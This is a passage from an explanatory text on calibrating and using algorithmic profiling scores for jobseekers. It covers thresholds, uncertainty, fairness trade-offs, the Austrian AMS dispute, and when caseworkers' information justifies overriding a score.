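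In *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) call this difference between predicted and actual loss the reliability gap. They studied models that predict a whole distribution, such as one over the number of days a patient will stay in hospital. A model is threshold-calibrated if, for every possible cutoff, its distributions are right on average among the people on each side. They proved that the gap is zero for all threshold rules if and only if the model is threshold-calibrated. Their algorithm achieves this by finding the cutoff with the largest error, splitting the data there, recalibrating each side separately and repeating.

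The guarantee covers average costs, not individual decisions. It is also weaker if an agency checks calibration only at its own threshold, because scores above a threshold of 0.45 could be right on average even if scores of 0.47 were too high and scores of 0.85 too low.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, looked for a measure that an analyst can estimate reliably from a sample and that also limits the harm from acting on the scores. The expected calibration error limits the harm but is hard to estimate when few people share the same score. The distance from calibration, which is the average amount by which scores would have to change to become perfectly calibrated, is easier to estimate.

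A model that is close to perfectly calibrated can still lead to very bad decisions. Suppose 75 of 100 jobseekers will find work, and a model gives each of them a score of 0.749 and the other 25 a score of 0.751. Changing every score by 0.001, to 0.75, would make the model perfectly calibrated. But an agency that supports jobseekers who score below 0.75 would support all 75 who did not need it and refuse all 25 who did.

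Their alternative is the cutoff calibration error. For any range of scores, the analyst takes the difference between the number of people who found work and the number the scores predicted, and divides it by the size of the whole sample. The cutoff calibration error is the largest such difference for any range, ignoring its sign:

max over ranges I of | (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ) |, summing over people with scores in I

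Among the 400 jobseekers, 18 more people than predicted found work in the two groups below the threshold, and 18 fewer than predicted did in the two groups above it. No other range of scores has a larger gap between the predicted and actual numbers, so the calibration error is 18/400 = 0.045.

Rossellini and colleagues proved that moving the threshold can reduce the average cost per person by at most 2 × (a + b) times this error. In this example, that limit is 9 units, while supporting the group at 0.47 saves 300/400 = 0.75 units. The limit is loose because it has to hold for every threshold an agency might use.

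The proof covers only rules under which a higher score never brings more support, so it does not cover Austria's plan to concentrate support on a middle group. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) generalises the error to combinations of several ranges, which suits rules whose decision changes more than once as the score rises.

Isotonic regression and logistic recalibration led to opposite decisions for the jobseeker at 0.47, and this work also helps in choosing between them. Rossellini and colleagues proved an upper limit on the cutoff calibration error that remains after isotonic regression. For logistic recalibration, they constructed a case where some error remains no matter how much data the analyst has. An agency with thousands of recent outcomes and a fixed threshold therefore has a good reason to prefer isotonic regression.

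### Where real thresholds come from

Any threshold t implies a ratio a/b = t/(1 − t), where a is the harm of refusing support to someone who stays unemployed and b is the harm of supporting someone who would have found work anyway. Sweden's threshold of 0.2 implies a ratio of 0.25, so unnecessary support counts as four times as bad as a mistaken refusal. Austria's 66% limit for group A implies a ratio of about 1.9, so a mistaken refusal counts as worse. Neither agency seems to have chosen its threshold by weighing these harms.

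*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), the Austrian developers' method paper, explains how to find the cutoff that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. But when it introduces the 66% and 25% limits, it mentions only the hit rate, the share of correct predictions. According to the letter to the ombud, AMS set the two limits to reach hit rates of about 80% and 85%. At least 80 of 100 people above the 66% limit got the required 90 days of work, and at most 15 of 100 people below the 25% limit got the required 180 days.

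The mathematician Paola Lopez objected that these thresholds came from technical considerations rather than employment policy, and could have been very different. *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (Kayser-Bril, 2019) reports her criticism and a rebuttal from Johannes Kopf of the AMS. Kopf addressed discrimination, saying that the agency was committed to spending half its resources on women and that women were underrepresented in group C. The letter had already defended the model's accuracy, arguing that the test was whether advisers would predict better on their own.

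That is a fair test of the predictions, but it does not justify the thresholds. Lopez seems to be right about them, since a target of 75% or 90% would have produced different groups. The hit rate is also an average over everyone in a group. If the model is calibrated, a person at 0.67 has a 67% chance of finding work, even if the hit rate for group A is 80%. And the developers measured hit rates only for groups A and C, leaving out the people in between.

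In *Bias does not equal bias* (2021), Lopez describes how several small deductions can together push a person below a threshold. Under the published coefficients, whether they do depends heavily on the starting point. If a man under 30 has a short-term chance of 0.70, a woman with the same record would have 0.67 and also be in group A, but with care responsibilities she would have 0.64 and be in group B. If the man's chance were 0.85, a woman over 50 with care responsibilities and the same record would have 0.68, so even three deductions would leave her in group A. Lopez's main concern is the 25% limit, where the people with the most disadvantages fall into group C and may lose support.

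Sweden's thresholds partly compensated for the fact that the first model did not account for the current spell of unemployment, and partly controlled how many people went to the private providers of Job Search Assistance. When the agency changed the thresholds in September 2022, it could recommend that programme after 180 days of unemployment instead of 250, which made more people eligible. Nothing suggests that how harmful a mistake was changed at the same time.

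### When capacity sets the threshold

An agency with 1,000 places on a course may give them to the 1,000 people with the lowest employment probabilities. Its threshold is then the highest score among those 1,000, and it moves as people join or leave the queue. Only the ranking determines who gets a place, so the same people would get places if the model halved every score.

A capacity threshold also keeps a program within budget when calibration fails. In Catalonia, a fixed threshold would have selected about twice as many people as planned in 2022. Taking the riskiest tenth of new arrivals each month would have selected the planned number, even with the same badly calibrated scores.

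Calibration errors still matter if they differ between groups. If a model overstates the chances of older jobseekers by 5 points and is accurate for everyone else, older people lose places to younger people with better prospects. Recalibrating everyone's scores with a single curve would not fix this, because it would not change the order of the queue.

Overrides also work differently because giving one person a place takes it from another. If the last place goes to someone with probability p instead of someone with a lower probability q, the expected loss is (a + b) × (p − q). Compared with giving the place to someone at 0.44, the expected loss is 3 units if it goes to the jobseeker at 0.47 and 41 if it goes to the jobseeker at 0.85.

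Costs and capacity can both limit who gets support. In Rambjer's model, the agency ranks jobseekers by how much it gains from supporting them and goes down the list until the budget runs out or there is nothing more to gain. With the costs used here, it would never support anyone whose predicted probability of employment is above 0.45. If places ran out at 0.30, the agency would miss out on the 14 units it could gain by supporting a person at 0.31, and losses like this are an argument for more places.

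### More places or better predictions

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the value of more capacity with that of a better model. It uses German records of 553,980 unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2015. The model predicted how many days each spell would last. When tested on spells from 2015, it explained 15% of the variation in length (an R² of 0.15), which is typical for predictions of this kind.

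About 15% of the spells lasted more than a year. If the agency reviewed the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells, it would find 28% of the people who became long-term unemployed. If it reviewed the top 25%, it would find 56%. To find three-quarters of them, it would have to review about 40% of jobseekers, because many people who stay unemployed for a year have unremarkable predictions.

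To compare the two ways of finding more of these people, they calculated a prediction-access ratio:

ratio = gain from more capacity / gain from better prediction

The comparison is between equal improvements, such as 10 points of capacity and 10 points of R², measured by how much each raises the share of the target group that the agency finds. In a simplified mathematical model, a small increase in capacity raises this share at least as much as an equal increase in R² when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the agency can look at no more people than the target group contains. Better prediction helps more when the predictive model is almost useless, or when it is nearly perfect and capacity matches the size of the group. Results from the German data were broadly similar.

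Sophisticated modelling added little over a decision tree four questions deep, which fits on one sheet of paper. The tree's R² was about 5% lower than the full model's, and it found 1–8% fewer of the target group. An agency using the tree could find as many by looking at a few more people.

However, ten points of capacity and ten points of R² do not cost the same. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues recommend expanding capacity only if its cost, divided by the cost of better prediction, is below the ratio. With a ratio of 2, expanding capacity is the better buy if it costs less than twice as much as improving prediction.

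They also assume that selecting someone who would have found work anyway does no harm. The assumption is reasonable for a short interview but not for an expensive course. It sets b = 0 in the cost formula, which gives a threshold of 1, so the agency should support everyone it has room for. With b = 55, extra places are worth adding only until the threshold reaches 0.45. The jobseeker at 0.47 would still miss out, by 2 units of expected cost.

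## How uncertain one person's probability is

Even if a model is calibrated, a jobseeker may differ from others with the same score in ways the model has no data on, and the score is an estimate with some error.

### The choice of comparison group

Suppose 1,000 jobseekers have a score of 0.47 and 470 of them find work, so the score is right for the group. The model has no data on who owns a car. Of the 500 people with a car, 275 find work (55%), and of the 500 without one, 195 do (39%). A second model that included car ownership would give car owners a score of 0.55 and everyone else 0.39. Both models are calibrated. But if an agency offers support only to people who score below 0.45, it would refuse a jobseeker without a car under the first model and support the same person under the second.

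This is the reference class problem in the philosophy of probability. Everyone belongs to many groups with different rates of finding work, and calibration does not determine which group is the correct one to use. The model with more information is usually more useful (here it lowers the Brier score from 0.249 to 0.243). But adding features does not reveal a person's one true probability, because each feature shrinks the group of comparable people until only the jobseeker is left.

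In Austria's system, the groups shrink quickly. Kocher (2021), then the labour minister, told parliament that the system compared each jobseeker with past jobseekers who had the same combination of characteristics. According to AMS, the developers worked with 1.2 million careers and 29,000 combinations, or about 41 people per combination on average. If 47% of 41 people found work, the standard error of that share (the typical error due to chance) is about 8 percentage points.

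A regression avoids this by assuming, for example, that a health problem lowers everyone's log-odds of finding work by the same amount. It can then estimate the effect from thousands of people instead of 41. The estimate is more precise, but it is wrong for anyone whose health problem affects their log-odds more or less than average.

### Chance in the outcome

Even if 0.47 is exactly right for everyone with the same inputs, nobody can tell from those inputs which 47 of 100 people will find work. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. More data on the same features cannot reduce it, although adding a new feature, such as car ownership, may.

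German data suggest that one person's probability is very uncertain. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, used administrative records to predict which unemployment spells would last more than a year. For each of 89,710 spells that began in 2016, they found the five most similar spells, judged by the models' inputs, and checked how often the outcomes agreed. Agreement was 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because only 12.8% of spells became long-term, five spells picked at random would have given about 0.78, so people with similar records had outcomes only slightly more alike than people picked at random.

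Chance in the outcome also explains a pattern that AMS reported to Austria's equal treatment ombud. More than 75% of its predictions were correct in the top and bottom thirds of the scale, but the share fell steadily towards the middle. This would happen even if every probability were exactly right, because a yes-or-no prediction for someone with a 0.50 chance of finding work has a 50% chance of being wrong. A low share of correct predictions in the middle does not show that the scores there are poor estimates.

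### Error in the estimate

Estimation error, or epistemic uncertainty, is the gap between the score and the actual rate among people with the same inputs. It comes mainly from the limited number of people in the training data, wrong or outdated inputs, and the choice of model.

For a logistic regression, statistical software can calculate the standard error of z, the total that the model converts into a probability. The standard error of the probability p is then approximately

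SE(p) ≈ p × (1 − p) × SE(z)

If SE(z) is 0.16, a predicted probability of 0.47 has a standard error of 0.04 and one of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.02, because the curve that turns z into a probability is flatter at 0.85.

Random forests and neural networks have no such simple formula, so analysts often use the bootstrap. They draw a new training set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. They refit the model, record the jobseeker's new score and repeat this a few hundred times. The standard deviation of those scores estimates the sampling error. In data like Catalonia's, where 85,398 people had 292,725 spells, the analyst should draw people instead of spells, because one person's spells tend to resemble each other. The bootstrap does not detect errors that recur in every round, such as those caused by a missing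 feature or a register that omits some jobs.

The simplest way to see how much a wrong input matters is to correct it and run the model again. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) lists coefficients for the Austrian model for young adults, in which a health impairment subtracts 0.82 from z. If a model with that coefficient gave someone 0.47 because the agency had failed to record an impairment, the corrected score would be 0.28, and the person would qualify for support in the running example. The same correction would lower 0.85 to 0.71, still far above the threshold. To estimate how large such errors usually are, an agency could check a random sample of files by hand and compare the scores before and after correction.

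Corrections can also be delayed. A Swedish caseworker can rerun the model during the meeting, but AMS planned to include a corrected value only at the next scheduled calculation.

An analyst can measure how much a person's probability depends on the choice of model by refitting with another method, other training years or another random starting point. A person's score can change a lot even when overall performance barely changes. Kern and colleagues' best model had an AUC of 0.770 when they trained it on six years of data and 0.763 with only the latest year, but individual scores could have changed much more than that small difference suggests.

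If the errors are independent, the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. Standard errors of 0.02 from sampling, 0.02 from inputs and 0.03 from the choice of model combine to about 0.04.

### What a standard error of 0.04 means near the threshold

If the standard error is 0.04, a score of 0.47 is half a standard error above the threshold of 0.45. Assuming the error is normally distributed, there is a 31% chance that the true value is below the threshold. A score of 0.85 is ten standard errors above the threshold.

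| Score | Standard error 0.02 | Standard error 0.04 | Standard error 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.6% | 11% | 27% |
| 0.55 | below 0.1% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 0.85 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

These percentages are right only if the errors follow a normal curve, the standard error is known, scores are not too high or too low on average, and, before the agency saw the score, true values slightly above and slightly below it were equally plausible. The assumption about the average matters most. In the invented data on 400 jobseekers, only 42% of people with a score of 0.47 found work. If that 5-point gap were a real bias, the chance that the true value is below the threshold would be 77%. At 0.85, sampling error is very unlikely to matter, but a serious mistake in the data could still mean that the true value is below 0.45.

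A 31% chance of being on the wrong side does not by itself justify an override. The expected cost depends on the average of the possible true values, which is still 0.47, so refusing has the lower expected cost by 2 units. With the costs used earlier, finding out the true value would save about 0.8 units on average at 0.47 and practically nothing at 0.85, so a quick check of the inputs might be worthwhile for the first jobseeker.

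### When good models disagree

An agency usually deploys one model, although others might have done about as well. Predictive multiplicity means that such models give the same person different predictions.

Junquera and Kern measured how often their Catalan models disagreed about who was at high risk of long-term unemployment. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

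Kappa is 1 when two models always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. With thresholds chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity, kappa was 0.67 between the random forest and gradient boosting, and 0.58 between the random forest and logistic regression. These values and the published accuracy figures imply that the first pair disagreed on about 16% of the 11,082 spells and the second on about 20%.

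Most of the disagreement between the forest and boosting came from their thresholds. The forest flagged about 68% of spells and boosting about 55%, so they would have disagreed on 13% of spells even if they had ranked everyone identically.

The stricter thresholds, which Junquera and Kern designed for a limited budget, give a cleaner comparison because both models flagged about 23% of spells. Kappa was 0.73, but about one in five of the spells the forest flagged would have lost the flag under boosting. For those people, access to support would depend on a technical choice they know nothing about. The agency would have had some reason to prefer the forest, however, because it ranked people better on this test set.

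Kappa compares categories, so it does not show whether two models gave a person 0.46 and 0.44 or 0.70 and 0.20. In 2023, Jamelle Watson-Daniels, David Parkes and Berk Ustun published a method that compares the probabilities themselves. For each person, it finds the lowest and highest probability given by any model of a certain type that performs almost as well as the best one. If the range for the first jobseeker were 0.41 to 0.52, the recommendation would depend on which of these models the agency picked. If the range for the second were 0.80 to 0.89, all of them would lead to the same recommendation. Averaging the scores of several good models makes the result depend less on any one of them, but the agency still has to decide which models to include.

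### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the actual outcome. For a jobseeker, the set can contain "finds work", "does not find work", both or, occasionally, neither.

The method needs people whose outcomes are known and who were not in the training data. For each of them, the analyst calculates a surprise score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome and is higher for more surprising outcomes. The analyst then finds a cutoff that covers slightly more than the desired share of the scores, so slightly more than 90% if the desired share is 90%. For a new jobseeker, the set includes every outcome whose score would not exceed the cutoff.

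For the 400 invented jobseekers, the cutoff for 90% coverage is 0.85, so the set includes every outcome with a probability of at least 0.15. At each of the four scores (0.15, 0.35, 0.47 and 0.85), both outcomes meet that threshold. Everyone's set therefore contains both outcomes, which satisfies the guarantee but gives a caseworker no useful information.

At 80%, the cutoff is 0.65, so the set includes outcomes with a probability of at least 0.35. Someone with a score of 0.85 now gets only "finds work", and someone with 0.15 gets only "does not find work". The other two groups still get both.

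Prediction sets often contain both answers because finding work is hard to predict. If someone's true chance is between 0.10 and 0.90, either single answer would be wrong more than 10% of the time, even if the estimate of that chance were exact. A set with both answers therefore does not mean it is uncertain whether the person's chance is above the threshold.

The guarantee also holds only on average. In the 80% example, the sets contain the right answer for 87% of all 400 people, but for only 72% of those with a score of 0.85. The guarantee assumes that new jobseekers resemble those used to set the cutoff, an assumption that fails when the labour market changes. For a yes-or-no outcome, a calibrated probability gives the caseworker more information than a conformal set. Conformal prediction is more useful for the length of unemployment, where it can give a range such as 60 to 300 days.

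### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated overall but wrong for women, migrants or older people. Suppose 1,000 people have a score of 0.47. Of the 800 who are under 50, 400 find work, and of the 200 who are 50 or older, 70 do. The total is 470, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. But the true rate is 50% for the younger group and 35% for the older one, and the agency would wrongly refuse support to all 200 older jobseekers.

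An analyst can check each group separately, but people belong to several groups at once. A model might be calibrated for women and for people over 50 but not for women over 50. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires the scores to be approximately right within every group on a chosen list, including overlapping ones:

| P(Y = 1 given score s and group g) − s | ≤ α, for every group g and score s

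Here α is the largest error the agency will tolerate. The algorithm finds a group and a range of scores where the average error is larger than α, shifts those scores to remove the error, and repeats. It eventually stops because each correction lowers the Brier score by at least a fixed amount.

Checking calibration within small groups takes a lot of data. Four yes-or-no traits, such as sex, migration background, disability and being over 50, make 16 groups, and dividing each into ten score ranges makes 160 cells. Measuring a rate near 50% with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 625 people, so the agency would need 100,000 recent outcomes even if people were spread evenly across the cells. Junquera and Kern's 11,082 spells would provide about 69 per cell, with a standard error of 6 points. Agencies therefore have to check fewer groups or accept larger errors.

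The agency must also record these traits. The corrections may then give different probabilities to a man and a woman with otherwise identical records, which is what caused the dispute in Austria.

### Why error rates differ between groups

Critics of a profiling model often ask for equal error rates. For instance, they say that among people who will not find work, the agency should not refuse support to older people more often than to younger ones. Equal error rates can conflict with calibration.

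In a hypothetical example, 100 younger and 100 older jobseekers each have a score of either 0.70 or 0.30, and the scores are exactly right in both groups.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.70 | 80 | 20 |
| People with a score of 0.30 | 20 | 80 |
| Find work | 62 | 38 |
| Do not find work | 38 | 62 |
| Of those who do not find work, refused support | 24 (63%) | 6 (10%) |

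With a threshold of 0.45, the agency refuses support to everyone whose predicted probability of employment is 0.70. Among people who will not find work, younger people are about six times as likely as older people to be refused support, although the model is equally well calibrated for both groups.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that such differences are unavoidable in general. Let π be the share of a group that finds work, A the average score of those who do, and B the average score of those who do not. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the share that finds work, so

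π = π × A + (1 − π) × B, and therefore π / (1 − π) = B / (1 − A)

If A and B are the same in two groups, the right-hand side is the same, so the base rate π must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where everyone who finds work has a score of 1 and everyone else has 0, so the formula no longer restricts π.

This theorem is about average scores, so a calibrated model can still have equal error rates at one particular threshold by coincidence. In a related result, Alexandra Chouldechova showed that if the groups have different base rates but equal error rates, the share of refused people who go on to find work must differ between them, provided the agency wrongly refuses at least some people.

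Junquera and Kern's figures for Catalonia imply that about 19% of the 2022 unemployment spells among people over 45 became long-term, compared with 13% among younger people. As is usual, the group with more long spells had higher rates of both correct and wrong flags. The random forest correctly flagged 82% of the long spells among older people and about 72% among younger people, but it also wrongly flagged 47% of older people's shorter spells and about 41% of younger people's. These differences do not show whether the model was worse calibrated for one group.

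The Flemish model has a similar problem. A study by Sam Desiere and Ludo Struyven, cited by Kern and colleagues, found that the model wrongly classified migrants, disabled people and older people as high-risk more often than other jobseekers. A simple rule produced smaller differences between groups but was less accurate.

An agency can equalise error rates by using a different threshold for each group, but it would then treat two people with the same true probability differently. If its only aim is to minimise the total harm from mistakes, it should use calibrated scores and one threshold. Equalising error rates serves a separate aim, which concerns who is harmed by the mistakes.

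### What happened in Germany when sex and nationality were left out

Kern and colleagues left sex and nationality out of their models, then tested whether the recommendations still differed between groups. They compared three rules for choosing which spells to support: the 10% with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment, the top 25%, or, in a rule inspired by Austria, the middle half.

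The table shows differences in the share that would get support, in percentage points. For example, −12 means the share was 12 points lower among non-Germans than among Germans.

| Who gets support | Women minus men, boosting | Non-Germans minus Germans, boosting | Non-Germans minus Germans, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by risk | +3 | −6 | −7 |
| Top 25% by risk | +7 | −12 | +1 |
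| Middle half | −3 | +23 | +20 |

The recommendations still varied with nationality when it was left out of the models, because other inputs, such as work history, are related to it. The rule for turning predictions into recommendations mattered even more, because non-Germans were less likely than Germans to be in the riskiest tenth but much more likely to be in the middle of the risk ranking. Training the models only on data from 2015 changed little.

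The choice of model mattered too. If the agency supported the top 25%, boosting put non-Germans at a clear disadvantage and logistic regression did not. But logistic regression ranked people less well (its AUC was 0.700, compared with 0.770 for boosting), so this result is not a good argument for using it.

The actual rate of long-term unemployment was only 1 percentage point higher for women than for men and 2 points lower for non-Germans than for Germans. Kern and colleagues conclude that the models tended to exaggerate existing differences. The recommendations did exaggerate them, but that does not show that the predicted risks were wrong. If everyone in one group had a true risk of 0.26 and everyone in another had 0.24, applying a cutoff of 0.25 to accurate predictions would select all of the first group and none of the second. The study did not measure calibration or error rates within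 groups.

The outcome data may also be less reliable for some groups. An unemployment spell could end because someone stopped contacting the agency without having found a job. If non-Germans did this more often, for example because they left the country, the models would underestimate their need for help.

### The dispute over women in the Austrian model

The published Austrian model subtracted 0.14 from z for women and a further amount for women, but not men, with care responsibilities. AMS said its regressions had found no effect of care responsibilities on men's chances. It also said that after a long spell of unemployment, women were more likely to find work than comparable men, so the models for those spells raised women's scores.

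AMS's main defence was that women were overrepresented in group B, which was meant to receive most of the support, and underrepresented in group C and especially in group A. Kocher argued that a probability cannot be unfair in itself and only reflects unfairness in the labour market.

*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* challenges this "harsh reality" argument. It points out that women are not a uniform group and that employers in some sectors prefer them, while the model distinguished only between production and service jobs. It also warns of a feedback loop. If people with low scores get less help, they will find work less often, and the next version of the model will learn from those results.

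An average for all women can also hide large differences among them. Allhutter et al. (2021) report in *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit* that the system put women with a "migration background" in the low-prospects group far more often than men. This is compatible with AMS's claim that women overall were underrepresented in that group.

Johannes Kopf gave an assurance that half of the agency's resources would go to women. In April 2019, however, AMS told the ombud that the share would not necessarily be 50% because the minister had changed the targets, though women would continue to receive a disproportionate share of support.

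The legal experts Kayser-Bril interviewed thought the system was probably unlawful. Catherine Barnard of Cambridge University said the caseworkers' discretion "would be no defense". *Können Algorithmen diskriminieren?* (Fröhlich and Spiecker, 2019) explains that the usual legal tool in German-speaking countries, a ban on disadvantaging people, applies to the decision and not to the algorithm's finding.

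Removing the deduction would not necessarily have helped women. If the deduction was accurate, a model without it would have overestimated women's chances and underestimated men's, and some women near the 66% limit would have moved into group A and lost support. AMS was right that a negative coefficient does not prove that women would get less help, but its argument applies only to women who end up in group B. Outsiders would also need separate calibration results for women and men to judge the predictions, and the agency's published hit rates do not provide them.

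Achterhold and colleagues ran what they believe is the first test of the model on real jobseekers. They used data on 678 people under 25 who registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014, and set aside 30% of them for testing. In the model for young adults, being a woman adds 0.20 to z instead of reducing it. Of the people the model placed in group A, 50% found the required 90 days of work, compared with 73% in the agency's documentation. Among everyone who did not find that much work, the share placed in group A was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. In this sample, women were therefore more likely than men to miss out on support because the model was too optimistic about them.

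The published rates imply that the model put only about 20 people from the test set in group A, roughly 18 women and 2 men. The 50% job-finding rate in this group therefore has a standard error of about 11 points, although the result was similar for all 678 people. Equalising error rates reduced the 19-point gap to 4 points, but the share of people in group A who found work fell from 50% to 38%.

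The reconstruction may also contain an error. According to a note, the coefficients are base-10 logarithms of odds ratios, but the standard formula needs natural logarithms. If the note is correct and the researchers did not convert the coefficients, their scores are too close to the middle and they put too few people in group A. But the note may be wrong, since it would mean that vocational school multiplies the odds of finding work by 12.6 instead of 3.

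## When a caseworker's own information justifies an override

In an interview, a caseworker may learn things that the model's inputs do not record. Bayes' rule shows how far they should move the probability. It is simplest with odds, which are p/(1 − p):

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the person will find work, divided by its probability if they won't. A ratio above 1 raises the predicted probability of employment, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

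Half of the 1,000 jobseekers with a score of 0.47 had no car. Of the 470 who found work, 195 had no car (41.5%), as did 305 of the 530 who did not (57.5%). The likelihood ratio for having no car is therefore 41.5/57.5 = 0.72. A score of 0.47 corresponds to odds of 0.89. Multiplying these odds by 0.72 gives odds of 0.64, or a probability of 0.39, which is the share of jobseekers without a car who found work (195 of 500).

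### How strong the evidence must be

An override makes sense if the evidence carries the probability across the threshold t. The likelihood ratio that takes a score of p exactly to the threshold is

[t / (1 − t)] / [p / (1 − p)]

| Score | Recommendation | Likelihood ratio needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Support | above 3.3 |
| 0.35 | Support | above 1.5 |
| 0.44 | Support | above 1.04 |
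| 0.47 | Refuse | below 0.92 |
| 0.55 | Refuse | below 0.67 |
| 0.70 | Refuse | below 0.35 |
| 0.85 | Refuse | below 0.14 |

When the predicted probability of employment is 0.47, slight evidence is enough to justify an override, and having no car easily qualifies. At 0.85, the evidence would have to be about seven times as common among people who stay unemployed as among those who find work. If having no car were as strong evidence at 0.85 as at 0.47, it would lower the probability only to 0.80.

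In Sweden in 2022, with a threshold of 0.2, a caseworker needed evidence with a likelihood ratio below 0.56 to justify an override for the woman with a score of 0.31. For someone with a score of 0.95, the ratio had to be below 0.013. Without the scores, their caseworkers could not tell which standard applied.

### How strong caseworkers' evidence usually is

German data give a rough idea of how far a caseworker's judgement should shift a score. *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,158 people who became unemployed in 2012 and early 2013. German caseworkers record whether they expect a new client to find a job within six months. Of the people they expected to find one, 62% did, compared with 43% of the others. Since 53% found work overall, the likelihood ratios are about 1.4 for a favourable verdict and 0.67 for an unfavourable one. Verdicts of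 that strength could move a score across a threshold of 0.45 only if it was between about 0.36 and 0.55.

Even this overstates what a caseworker's verdict adds, because caseworkers partly judge by things a model already uses, such as age and work history. When van den Berg and colleagues accounted for a random forest's prediction and the jobseeker's own forecast, the gap between favourable and unfavourable verdicts shrank from 19 percentage points to 7. For someone with an even chance of finding work, that implies ratios of about 1.13 and 0.87, which could change the decision only for scores between 0.42 and 0.48.

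These figures are averages, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't record how sure the caseworker was. A few interviews probably provide very strong evidence, while most provide almost none.

Jobseekers' own forecasts were more informative. Nearly half said they were 100% certain to find a job within six months, and 66% of them did. Of those who put their chances at 50%, only 29% found one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.35 before adjusting for information already in the model. A caseworker should therefore judge a forecast by how often people who make it find work.

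The jobseekers gave these forecasts in confidence to an independent survey company. Van den Berg and colleagues warn that people may answer strategically if the agency asks. If a pessimistic forecast could get someone a place on a course, jobseekers with good prospects would also have a reason to give one, and such forecasts would be weaker evidence.

### The review band

Suppose interviews rarely yield evidence stronger than a factor of two in either direction, so the likelihood ratio is almost always between 0.5 and 2. For evidence of strength k, the scores that an interview can reverse run

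from t / (t + k(1 − t)) to kt / (kt + 1 − t)

With t = 0.45 and k = 2, this review band runs from 0.29 to 0.62. The jobseeker at 0.47 is well inside it and the one at 0.85 is far outside. If k were 3, the band would run from 0.21 to 0.71. For Sweden's threshold of 0.2, k = 2 gives a band of 0.11 to 0.33.

Here k is the combined strength of everything the caseworker learns. Three pieces of evidence with ratios of 0.8 each combine to 0.51 if they are independent among people who find work and among people who do not, but often they aren't. For example, someone without a car may also report a long commute and trouble getting to early shifts. Multiplying all three ratios would count much the same problem three times.

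### Where an hour of caseworker time is worth most

Concentrating on cases near the threshold can be worthwhile even though the choice there seems to matter little. For the jobseeker at 0.47, the options differ by 2 units before the interview, but the interview may change that difference.

Suppose an hour's interview leaves a good or a bad impression. Two-thirds of the people who will find work make a good impression, and two-thirds of those who won't make a bad one, so the likelihood ratio is 2 for a good impression and 0.5 for a bad one. If the predicted probability of employment is 0.47, 51% of interviews leave a bad impression, which lowers the probability to 0.31. Supporting the person then saves 14.3 units compared with refusing support, so the interview is worth 0.51 × 14.3 = 7.3 units on average.

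| Score | Interviews that reverse the recommendation | Saving per reversal | Value of the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 43% | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.40 | 47% | 12.1 | 5.7 |
| 0.47 | 51% | 14.3 | 7.3 |
| 0.55 | 48% | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.60 | 47% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.85 | 0% | – | 0 |

The value of an interview peaks at 8.3 units, when the score is at the threshold. If an hour of caseworker time costs 3 units, interviews are worthwhile for scores between about 0.35 and 0.56, a narrower range than the one in which they can reverse a decision. At a score of 0.47, new information is also worth much more than removing a standard error of 0.04 from the score, which saves only about 0.8 units.

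When weak evidence barely justifies an override, a caseworker who follows the recommendation anyway does little harm, and the agency has little reason to argue about it. For example, a likelihood ratio of 0.90 lowers the employment probability from 0.47 to 0.444, just below the threshold, and an override then saves about 0.6 units.

### Age counted twice, and the signed job offer

The rule works only if the score is calibrated and the caseworker's evidence adds information that the model's inputs don't already provide. Strictly, the likelihood ratio should compare people with the same score, not jobseekers in general.

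Suppose a 58-year-old has a score of 0.47, and being that age has a likelihood ratio of 0.6. The model has already accounted for age, which lowered the score from 0.60 to 0.47. A caseworker who thinks 58 is a difficult age and applies the 0.6 again gets 0.35, and wrongly overrides. The resulting loss is only 2 units at 0.47, but the same reasoning would lead to overrides at scores up to 0.57, where the loss is 12 units.

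To avoid this, caseworkers have to know what the model uses. Swedish caseworkers now see a ranked list of factors, which helps because they should not count any factor on it again. The list could also mislead them, because an input missing from the top of the list may still have affected the score. If an input is wrong, the caseworker should rerun the model with the correct value so that the model can weigh it together with the other inputs.

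Some evidence, by contrast, is so strong that the score hardly matters. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

For a jobseeker, the equivalent is a signed job offer. Suppose 10% of the people who will find work have a signed offer by the time of the interview, compared with 0.2% of those who won't (their offers later fall through). The likelihood ratio is 50, which raises a score of 0.20 to 0.93. According to Rambjer, under the Swedish rules a job or course of study that starts within 90 days normally rules out support, although the caseworker can still decide otherwise.

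Such evidence can also justify an override when the predicted probability is 0.85. If a jobseeker is about to start months of medical treatment and the likelihood ratio for that information is 0.05, the probability of employment falls to 0.22. However, a course may not help them, which is a separate reason not to offer one.

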